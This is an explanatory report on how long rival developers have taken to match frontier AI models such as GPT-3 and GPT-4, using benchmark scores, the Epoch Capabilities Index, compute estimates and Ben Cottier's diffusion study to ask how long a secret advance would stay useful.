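# How long rival developers take to match frontier AI results, and how long a secret advance would stay useful

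## What counts as matching a frontier result

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the best systems at a given date make up the frontier. When one company announces a model with a new capability, competitors usually release a roughly equal model some months later. Governments now care how long that delay is. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his remark as a plain statement of the case against slowing down.

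A government might try to lengthen its lead by building the most advanced AI itself under national-security secrecy. Nobody knows how many months the secrecy would add. The closest evidence is how long rivals have taken to match results that companies announced publicly, and those figures depend a good deal on what counts as a match.

Most of the systems concerned are language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An open-weight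 model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all.

Claims that one model has matched another nearly always rest on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most other people get wrong.

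### Four dates at which the clock can start

A new capability has at least four dates: when researchers discover that a method works, when the company finishes training a model that uses it, when the company announces the model, and when the public gets access. Outsiders seldom learn the first two. The hold time is how long a developer has a result internally before announcing it.

A model can also be announced months before it is available to use. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained through rewards for good answers to work through a problem at length before it replies. Epoch lists its publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

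A hypothetical example shows how much the definition of a match matters. Laboratory A makes an advance, and its rival, laboratory B, releases a model with the same score on 1 August of the following year.

| Event at laboratory A | Date | Months until B's release |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the method | 1 February, year 1 | 18 |
| Training ends | 1 August, year 1 | 12 |
| Announcement | 1 November, year 1 | 9 |
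| Public access | 1 February, year 2 | 6 |

For this one pair of models, someone could defend any figure from six to eighteen months for the replication lag. The lag is measured from the public announcement of the first model to the release of the rival's, which makes it nine months here. Announcements are a practical starting point because they leave a dated public record and rivals can begin to react to them before they can use the model.

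The lag can still mislead anyone who wants to know how long a secret stays useful. A secret's useful lifetime ends when a rival has the same advance or an equally good substitute. Suppose B's researchers had found the same method in May of year 1, then spent over a year getting enough chips to use it. The useful lifetime of A's secret would have been three months, while the replication lag would still have been nine.

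### Score, scale and method

A rival can match a frontier model's score, training scale or method without matching the other two. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch estimates that R1's training used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, yet R1 scored far above GPT-4 on Epoch's combined index (139.3 against 125.8).

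Matching a method is harder to observe, because a benchmark score shows very little about which methods a developer used. The method of interest is usually an algorithmic advance, meaning a change in how developers build or train models that yields more capability from the same compute or makes a new capability possible.

Whether a model's scores match the frontier depends on who chose the tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) found that, on the results DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

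The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Some were private benchmarks, whose questions stay unpublished so that developers cannot easily train on them. On the public GPQA Diamond, V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 60. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it is hard to argue that it picked the ones that made V4 look bad. The eight-month figure deserves more weight than the two-month one as an estimate of how far behind a rival is.

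The measured lag also depends on which capabilities are tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. Its overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months. In cyber security it resembled Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is a lag of four months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, suggests the opposite for cyber security. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months overall in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities that October. The two bodies do not strictly contradict each other, because the dates, models and tests differ, but a lag in one field may not apply to another.

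Scores also vary with testing conditions. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a prompt the developer supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Epoch AI attributes a difference between its score for one model and an outside figure to test settings, which test administrators often fail to report. A rival that scores two or three points lower on a single benchmark may therefore be equally capable.

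### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another drawback of single benchmarks is that they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common.

Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Some results come from Epoch's own test runs and some from outside leaderboards. For several older tests, they come from the developers, as Epoch's *Included benchmarks* shows.

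The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different tests. Suppose one model took an easy old test and a middling one, and a second model took the middling test and a hard new one. Their scores on the middling test show which model is stronger, and their other scores then help to show how easy the old test was and how hard the new one is. With enough shared tests, a statistical fit can put every model and benchmark on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out this approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

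The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three unknowns: the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch illustrates the slope with two tests that share a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39 per cent for a model at 140 to 59 per cent for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25 per cent to 72 per cent. A ten-point difference in capability between two models is therefore easier to miss on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

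The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the published one. At that pace, one point corresponds to roughly four weeks.

Each score comes with a 90 per cent credible interval, meaning that there is a 90 per cent probability that the true value lies inside it, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The intervals cover uncertainty in the fit but not the chance that a developer has tuned a model to well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI acknowledges would make the index overrate that model.

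These uncertainties are large enough to change whether one model counts as matching another. In the table behind Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models, o3 scores 146.8 (uncertainty range 144.5 to 148.8) and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 144.6 (141.0 to 147.2). Epoch treats scores within one point as equal in that comparison, so V3.2 falls short. But Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, and in its May 2026 data the scores are 147.3 and 146.5. Under the same rule, V3.2 now counts as matching o3, with a lag of 346 days from o3's announcement or 229 days from its release.

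The measured lag depends on the definition of a match. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models is four months if a match means that the older model is no longer significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher.

A single number also cannot fully capture what models can do, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A rival could therefore match Claude on the index and still be behind in programming. The ECI is a reasonable default for comparing general-purpose models over several years, but it is a poor measure of any one skill.

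### Closed, Chinese and open-weight rivals

The rivals that catch up fall into three overlapping groups. The closed American labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are the nearest to one another. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. That gap is a few months of progress at the pace they measured.

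According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. When Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai lag behind American ones, the delay therefore partly reflects their access to chips, and not all of it is time spent working out what the Americans had done.

Open-weight developers make up the third group, and the time they take to catch up determines when a capability becomes available to anyone with suitable hardware. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight while the American frontier has stayed closed, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely measure the same models. But Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind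 earlier frontier scores on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, 177 days behind.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. Developers do not always release their best work, and a laboratory holding back a stronger model is further ahead than it appears from the public frontier (the best of the announced models).

A matching model shows that a rival has reached an equal result, but not that it found the same algorithm. The rival may, for example, have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can acquire much of the stronger model's ability this way without learning how its makers produced it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them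 deny it.

A rival may also match a result by using more compute or a different method that works as well. xAI's Grok 3 came out a month after DeepSeek's R1 and scored 138.7 on the index, compared with R1's 139.3. Epoch estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek, so the two companies are very unlikely to have trained their models the same way.

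## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. Training it on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers had usually given earlier language models extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often perform a new task, such as translation or three-digit arithmetic, from a few examples in its prompt.

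OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the model's architecture, training process and hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as the number of layers. OpenAI did not release the weights, the training code or the full dataset, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through the company's online service. Rivals therefore knew fairly well what to build, but each had to pay for its own training run.

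Part of the idea was public even earlier. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves as developers add parameters, data and compute. The formulas implied that a much larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, would be better by a predictable amount.

### A study of nine models

The fullest account of what rivals did after GPT-3 is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 during a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on it, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly.

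Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters on every token) trained to predict text, using at least 10²³ FLOP and roughly as much data as the scaling laws required. The compute threshold is about a third of GPT-3's training compute. Seven of the nine models met the definition, and by September 2022 he had found 13 that did. Under his stricter test for a replication, the developer had to train the same architecture from scratch and get scores within 2 per cent of the original's on the same benchmarks.

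DeepMind was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best existing language models, including GPT-3, on 81 per cent of the tasks on which it compared them.

The first explicit copy of GPT-3 took much longer. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3 was announced. It published the training code and let researchers apply for the weights. On average across 14 benchmarks, OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3, so it only just passed the test for a replication.

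That verdict has not held up well. People who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and in January 2023 Cottier added a note that it was very likely significantly less capable overall. He told a reader that he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. The next candidate is GLM-130B, a new design rather than a copy of GPT-3, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, although its developers had chosen the comparisons. Whichever model counts, outside researchers waited about two years for weights of roughly GPT-3's quality, and 23 months is probably an underestimate.

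Cottier warns in the study's database that the data are incomplete and do not always come from the most reliable sources. The dates are more certain than the costs, some of which he could estimate only to within a factor of ten.

### Chinese and Korean models

Several Asian developers announced very large models before Meta did. According to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released CPM, a Chinese model, about six months after GPT-3, but it had only 2.6 billion parameters. Four of the five later models below had more parameters than GPT-3.

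| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Cottier's judgement against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | 207 | Clearly worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 | Even odds that it was at least as good |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | October 2021 | 245 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | December 2021 | 260 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
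| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | August 2022 | 130 | Probably better |

The parameter counts are a poor guide to quality, because a developer can build a huge network and then train it on too little text. A common rule of thumb estimates the training compute of a dense model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Huawei's team trained PanGu-α on about 40 billion tokens, which gives 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth as much. The team published almost no test results for the largest version. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that PanGu-α was clearly weaker than GPT-3.

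HyperCLOVA is harder to judge. Naver's announcement mentioned 560 billion tokens, which would imply more than twice GPT-3's compute, but an outside database gave a figure less than a tenth as large without citing a source. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described Naver's work at length but gave details only for models of up to 82 billion parameters. Outsiders had little information about the 204-billion-parameter version beyond a press release.

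Language also made the models hard to compare. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mainly on English, while many of the Chinese developers trained and tested their models only in Chinese, so the models shared few benchmarks. The favourable assessment of Yuan 1.0 is based on compute, as Inspur reported using about 12 per cent more than OpenAI had. Baidu was less specific about how much compute it used for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

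### Gopher's unannounced year

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not publish a paper about it until December 2021, so anyone measuring OpenAI's lead during 2021 would have missed the strongest rival now known.

The public evidence at the time pointed to a longer lag. In VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*, Jack Clark, known for his policy work at OpenAI, called HyperCLOVA "notable" for its scale and as a sign that several developers were now building GPT-3-style models. HyperCLOVA came 12 months after GPT-3. Before DeepMind announced Gopher, Last Week in AI listed GPT-3's competitors, including Jurassic-1, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, and a model from NVIDIA and Microsoft. An observer who doubted that HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3 would have chosen the largest Jurassic-1 model, which AI21 Labs announced in August 2021, and reported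 a lag of 15 months, although Gopher was already eight months old by then.

OpenAI had also held back a result. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before OpenAI announced it. A senior member of OpenAI has confirmed that the company delayed the paper. The gap between the two labs therefore depends on which dates one compares.

| Start | End | Months |
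|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces GPT-3 | DeepMind finishes training Gopher | 7 |
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-3 (estimate) | DeepMind finishes training Gopher | 14 |
| OpenAI announces GPT-3 | DeepMind announces Gopher | 19 |

The seven-month figure compares OpenAI's public date with DeepMind's private one, so it does not measure replication lag. The lag between public dates was about 19 months, and even that figure is generous to DeepMind, which published a paper but did not release the model. The 14-month figure is the best estimate of how long OpenAI had a capability that DeepMind lacked.

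Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Because this work was already under way when GPT-3 came out, the seven months also don't quite measure DeepMind's reaction time. Cottier thought DeepMind's speed was unusual for so large a jump in compute and engineering.

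Other developers may also have matched GPT-3 privately. One reader of the study guessed that Anthropic, whose staff included people who had made GPT-3, had done so by mid-2021. Anthropic had published no such model by then, so the guess is hard to check.

### The cost of a copy

The main obstacle for most developers was the cost of compute. Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta each spent, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

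| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mostly because Meta used NVIDIA's A100 chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the older V100s OpenAI had used. In a typical project to build a GPT-3-like model, compute still cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 81 times.

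Engineering skill was the next obstacle. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide it among hundreds of chips, keep them all in use and find the faults when training goes wrong. Nearly every team that succeeded had at least ten people.

More money for compute could make up for some lack of skill. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because they would have had to succeed almost on the first try, using their own hardware. With $10 million, four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models could have done it. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years after GPT-3's release came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

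Meta's project to copy GPT-3 lasted about 78 days, including 33 days of training, which ended in January 2022. Meta must therefore have started in the autumn of 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI's announcement. Those 17 months made up most of the 23-month lag, and another four months passed between the end of training and publication.

A copy soon became cheaper still. In March 2022 DeepMind published research on a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. The researchers gave a formula for a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, in terms of its parameters N and its training tokens D:

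L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

GPT-3's parameter and token counts give a predicted loss of about 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss, but by the rule of thumb above it needs only 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. This saving is approximate because two models with equal loss can still differ on particular tasks. It came from a published algorithmic advance that any developer with enough text could use.

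### What helped rivals along

Cottier ranked publicity as the most important factor in speeding up rivals. OpenAI had written its paper to avoid hype, and for about six weeks few people paid attention to it. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of their peak until 11 July 2020. Then early users of the online service began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and searches peaked within two weeks.

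Rival developers also had help from sponsors and free software. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing time to EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. French state agencies paid about €3 million for the computing behind BLOOM, an open model that an international group released in July 2022. Part of the code for OPT-175B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1 came from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's free program for training language models across many chips.

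The details in OpenAI's paper helped rivals only modestly. Cottier estimated that knowing all the hyperparameters saves about 8 per cent of the compute needed for a replication. EleutherAI spent about two extra months, and Meta about two extra weeks, because they did not have OpenAI's training code. These figures are rough, but they suggest that keeping the code secret did little to slow a well-staffed company.

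DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but in his view they did not appreciate before GPT-3 how useful such a model would be or how reliably scale would improve it. He guessed that GPT-3 brought their own work forward by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He gave the same estimate and range for how long another developer would have taken to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published nothing. That second estimate is the closest the study comes to estimating how long a secret would stay useful. It is a judgement about a hypothetical, and its range includes both a brief advantage and a substantial one.

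### Unable or unwilling

Some groups could have copied GPT-3 and chose not to, so a long lag does not prove that it was hard to copy. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI built GPT-3, but she was unsure it would have been a priority. Google finished PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3, around November 2021, about 18 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Cottier attributed the delay mainly to a lack of interest in scaling.

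Even developers who wanted a model like GPT-3 had little reason to make an exact copy. Researchers get more credit for a larger model, or for one that works in another language, than for repeating a known result. All nine GPT-3-like models that Cottier found from the period between the releases of GPT-3 and OPT-175B differed from GPT-3 in design, data or training method. Counting only explicit replications therefore overstates how long rivals needed to become able to build such a model.

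EleutherAI's founders set out to replicate GPT-3, but their best result was GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller and weaker model released in February 2022. Sid Black, who did most of the work on that model, said the group had too few chips and estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that it had the necessary skills. Cottier thought this estimate was overconfident, but still put the chance that the group would have replicated GPT-3 by that date, if it had had enough compute, at more than 20 per cent.

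The 18 months Google took and EleutherAI's failure to finish thus had different causes. Only EleutherAI's cause was likely to last, because chips would stay expensive for a volunteer group. Cottier thought that by late 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Google was putting more resources into scaling language models than either OpenAI or DeepMind.

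## GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and withheld both the model's weights and the method it used to build it. It had also withheld GPT-3's weights, but had explained how it built that model. No leading laboratory had previously withheld the method behind a landmark model.

GPT-4 was well ahead of every other public model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, it scored 86.4 per cent, while the best language model from any other developer scored 70.7. On HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python programs, the scores were 67.0 and 26.2. OpenAI chose these tests, but the gaps are so wide that GPT-4 was almost certainly ahead.

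### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard kind of network for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict text, then refined it using human judgements of its answers. The company gave no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with some outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

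Even the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-4 report revealed little. One plots prediction error against compute for GPT-4 and smaller models, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers cannot recover the actual figure. Within weeks, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture.

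GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards that OpenAI published with the report. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between the end of training and release at 218 days, which implies that training ended around 8 August. OpenAI therefore held the model for seven months. It began recruiting outside experts to test it that August, and said in its launch statement, reproduced on Willison's blog, that it had spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour. Some people had used GPT-4 before the announcement without knowing it, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot already ran on it.

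OpenAI also worried that the launch would make other developers race. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than it had with GPT-3 would slow the race, but OpenAI still released the model in March. The forecasters' prediction about publicity fits Cottier's finding that publicity did more than anything else to speed up GPT-3's rivals.

### The first American match

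Anthropic was the first rival to match GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its Claude 3 Opus, announced on 4 March 2024, scores 126.6 points against GPT-4's 125.8. Epoch AI dates the model version to 29 February, but the lag is just under 12 months on either date.

The table lists the main matches on the index, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. Lags run from GPT-4's announcement.

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI | Lag (months) |
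|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 (118.6–130.4) | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 126.6 (120.3–130.4) | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 (118.2–128.3) | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 127.8 (119.3–130.3) | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 (122.1–131.4) | 18 |

The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are almost the same, so the index shows that Claude 3 Opus was about as good as GPT-4, but not that it was better. Still, GPT-4 held first place for a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led the index for as long. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

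### Earlier claims of parity

Google had claimed to beat GPT-4 before Anthropic did. It announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 and reported 90.0 per cent on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86.4. But OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five example questions and taken one answer, while Google had Gemini Ultra work through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Under OpenAI's procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below GPT-4. It did beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, with 74.4 per cent.

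The evidence that Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4 is mixed, so it is fairest to call it a near match. Google did not release it to the public until 8 February 2024. Counting it as a match would shorten the replication lag by less than a month, from about 12 months to nearly 11.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. Its index score of 132.3 is well above GPT-4's, but that score is based on versions that Google released in May and September, so it does not show that the February version had already overtaken GPT-4.

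The weakest evidence for an early match comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and would put the lag at four months. In tests run by Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 35 per cent, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33. The difference is well within the margin of error. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent, and the test was so hard for the models of 2023 that it barely separated them. On the full index, Claude 2 is almost seven points behind GPT-4, or about half a year of progress at the usual pace.

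The estimated lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. Epoch scores the June 2023 version at 121.7, four points below the March original. Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 scores 121.1, and Epoch treats scores within one point as equal, so it matched the June version after only five months. That result is hard to believe, because Claude Instant was Anthropic's cheaper, lighter model but scores higher than Claude 2. Scores for 2023 models have wide uncertainty intervals, so small differences between them mean little. The 12-month figure is better supported, because Claude 3 Opus also scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, far above GPT-4.

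### Chinese and open-weight matches

In Epoch's data, the longest Chinese lag since 2023 is 14 months. DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, fits that lag. It scores 0.2 points below GPT-4, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. It also scored 42 per cent on GPQA Diamond, nine points more than GPT-4, which makes the 14-month date more credible. The first Chinese model clearly above GPT-4 in Epoch's data is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which came 18 months after GPT-4.

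Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), described its GLM-4 model as close to GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. A version from mid-2024 scored 36 per cent when Epoch tested it on GPQA Diamond, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4 from November 2023, and 48 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. GLM-4 may have been about level with the original GPT-4, but on this test it scored well below the models Zhipu named.

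Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is usually given as the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. Matuschak's notes page *LLaMa* puts the open-weight lag at about 16 months on the public benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 per cent on MMLU, two points above GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis using the machine-learning test WeirdML, also found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability.

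DeepSeek-V2 was also open-weight, so if it counts as the first Chinese match, it should count as the first open-weight match too. That cuts the open-weight lag to 14 months. The 16-month figure holds only if a match requires a higher score than DeepSeek-V2's.

A single public test is a poor way to judge when rivals matched GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, even the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) scored 72.6 per cent by July 2024, more than five points above GPT-4. But it had caught up at little else, and on the index it is more than ten points below GPT-4.

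Cloutier and colleagues instead averaged four benchmarks, with each score expressed relative to the best of the period. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4's predecessor in ChatGPT, scored 75.7, and no open-weight model they tested passed it until Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. Open-weight developers look slower on this measure than on the index, where Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, had narrowly passed GPT-3.5 Turbo by December 2023.

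The same authors found that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from May 2024, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek released V3 that December, about seven months after GPT-4o. Open-weight rivals were catching up partly because OpenAI's models were improving more slowly. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. On Epoch's index, GPT-4o scored only 2.7 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier, while the frontier has typically risen about 13 points a year.

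### Why it took a year or more

The first obstacle was computing power. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (90 per cent confidence interval 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵), based on public information about the training hardware and duration. The central estimate is almost 70 times the compute used for GPT-3 and about eight times that used for PaLM, the large model Google announced in April 2022.

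Training the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, took 1.7 million hours on NVIDIA A100 chips. At the same efficiency, GPT-4's estimated compute would have taken 47 million chip-hours, about 27 times as many. A year later Meta passed GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with 47 times as much compute as Llama 2. Assembling that much hardware and learning to use it probably accounts for much of the 16 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

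Chip supply, as well as money, helps explain the delay. Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million to train Mistral Large, released in February 2024. Epoch calculates that €20 million would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a price of €1.90 an hour for NVIDIA's newer H100 chip. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's compute would cost about €37 million. Several start-ups could have raised that much, but they would also have needed about 8,000 H100s for 100 days, and those chips were in short supply for much of 2023.

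A developer with enough chips still had to use them well. OpenAI could not afford to try out many settings on a model the size of GPT-4, so it had to choose them from much smaller runs. Its engineers built training software and optimisation methods that behaved predictably as they added compute. They then fitted a formula for the model's loss:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The constants a and b determine how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the main run began, used it to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on most of the HumanEval problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

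The general form of the equation was already public, but OpenAI kept back the work that made small runs a reliable guide to large ones. A rival without it risked spending tens of millions of dollars on training with badly chosen settings. The work also required many people, including 24 whom OpenAI credits with "training run babysitting" and separate teams for hardware faults, data and software.

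Rivals needed far more text than GPT-3's developers had used. DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Rivals also could not easily avoid the cost of training a large model by refining a smaller one. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before human feedback as after it, so most of that ability came from the expensive first stage of training.

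### What became public about the design

Unconfirmed accounts of GPT-4's architecture began circulating in the summer of 2023. The most detailed came that July from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm that later published Cloutier and colleagues' article. SemiAnalysis described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a network divided into many blocks of which only a few process each token. It estimated that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI did not confirm these figures at the time.

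There is no good public evidence that the leaked details helped rivals. Google had announced GLaM, a mixture-of-experts language model, in December 2021, more than a year before GPT-4. Meta later matched GPT-4 with a dense model. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture of experts that uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters at a time, but DeepSeek could have taken the idea from published research.

A leak could still have saved a rival some failed experiments, or reassured its managers that a mixture of experts would work at this scale. Companies seldom say which rumours influenced them. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters would save a rival little compute, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for GPT-4.

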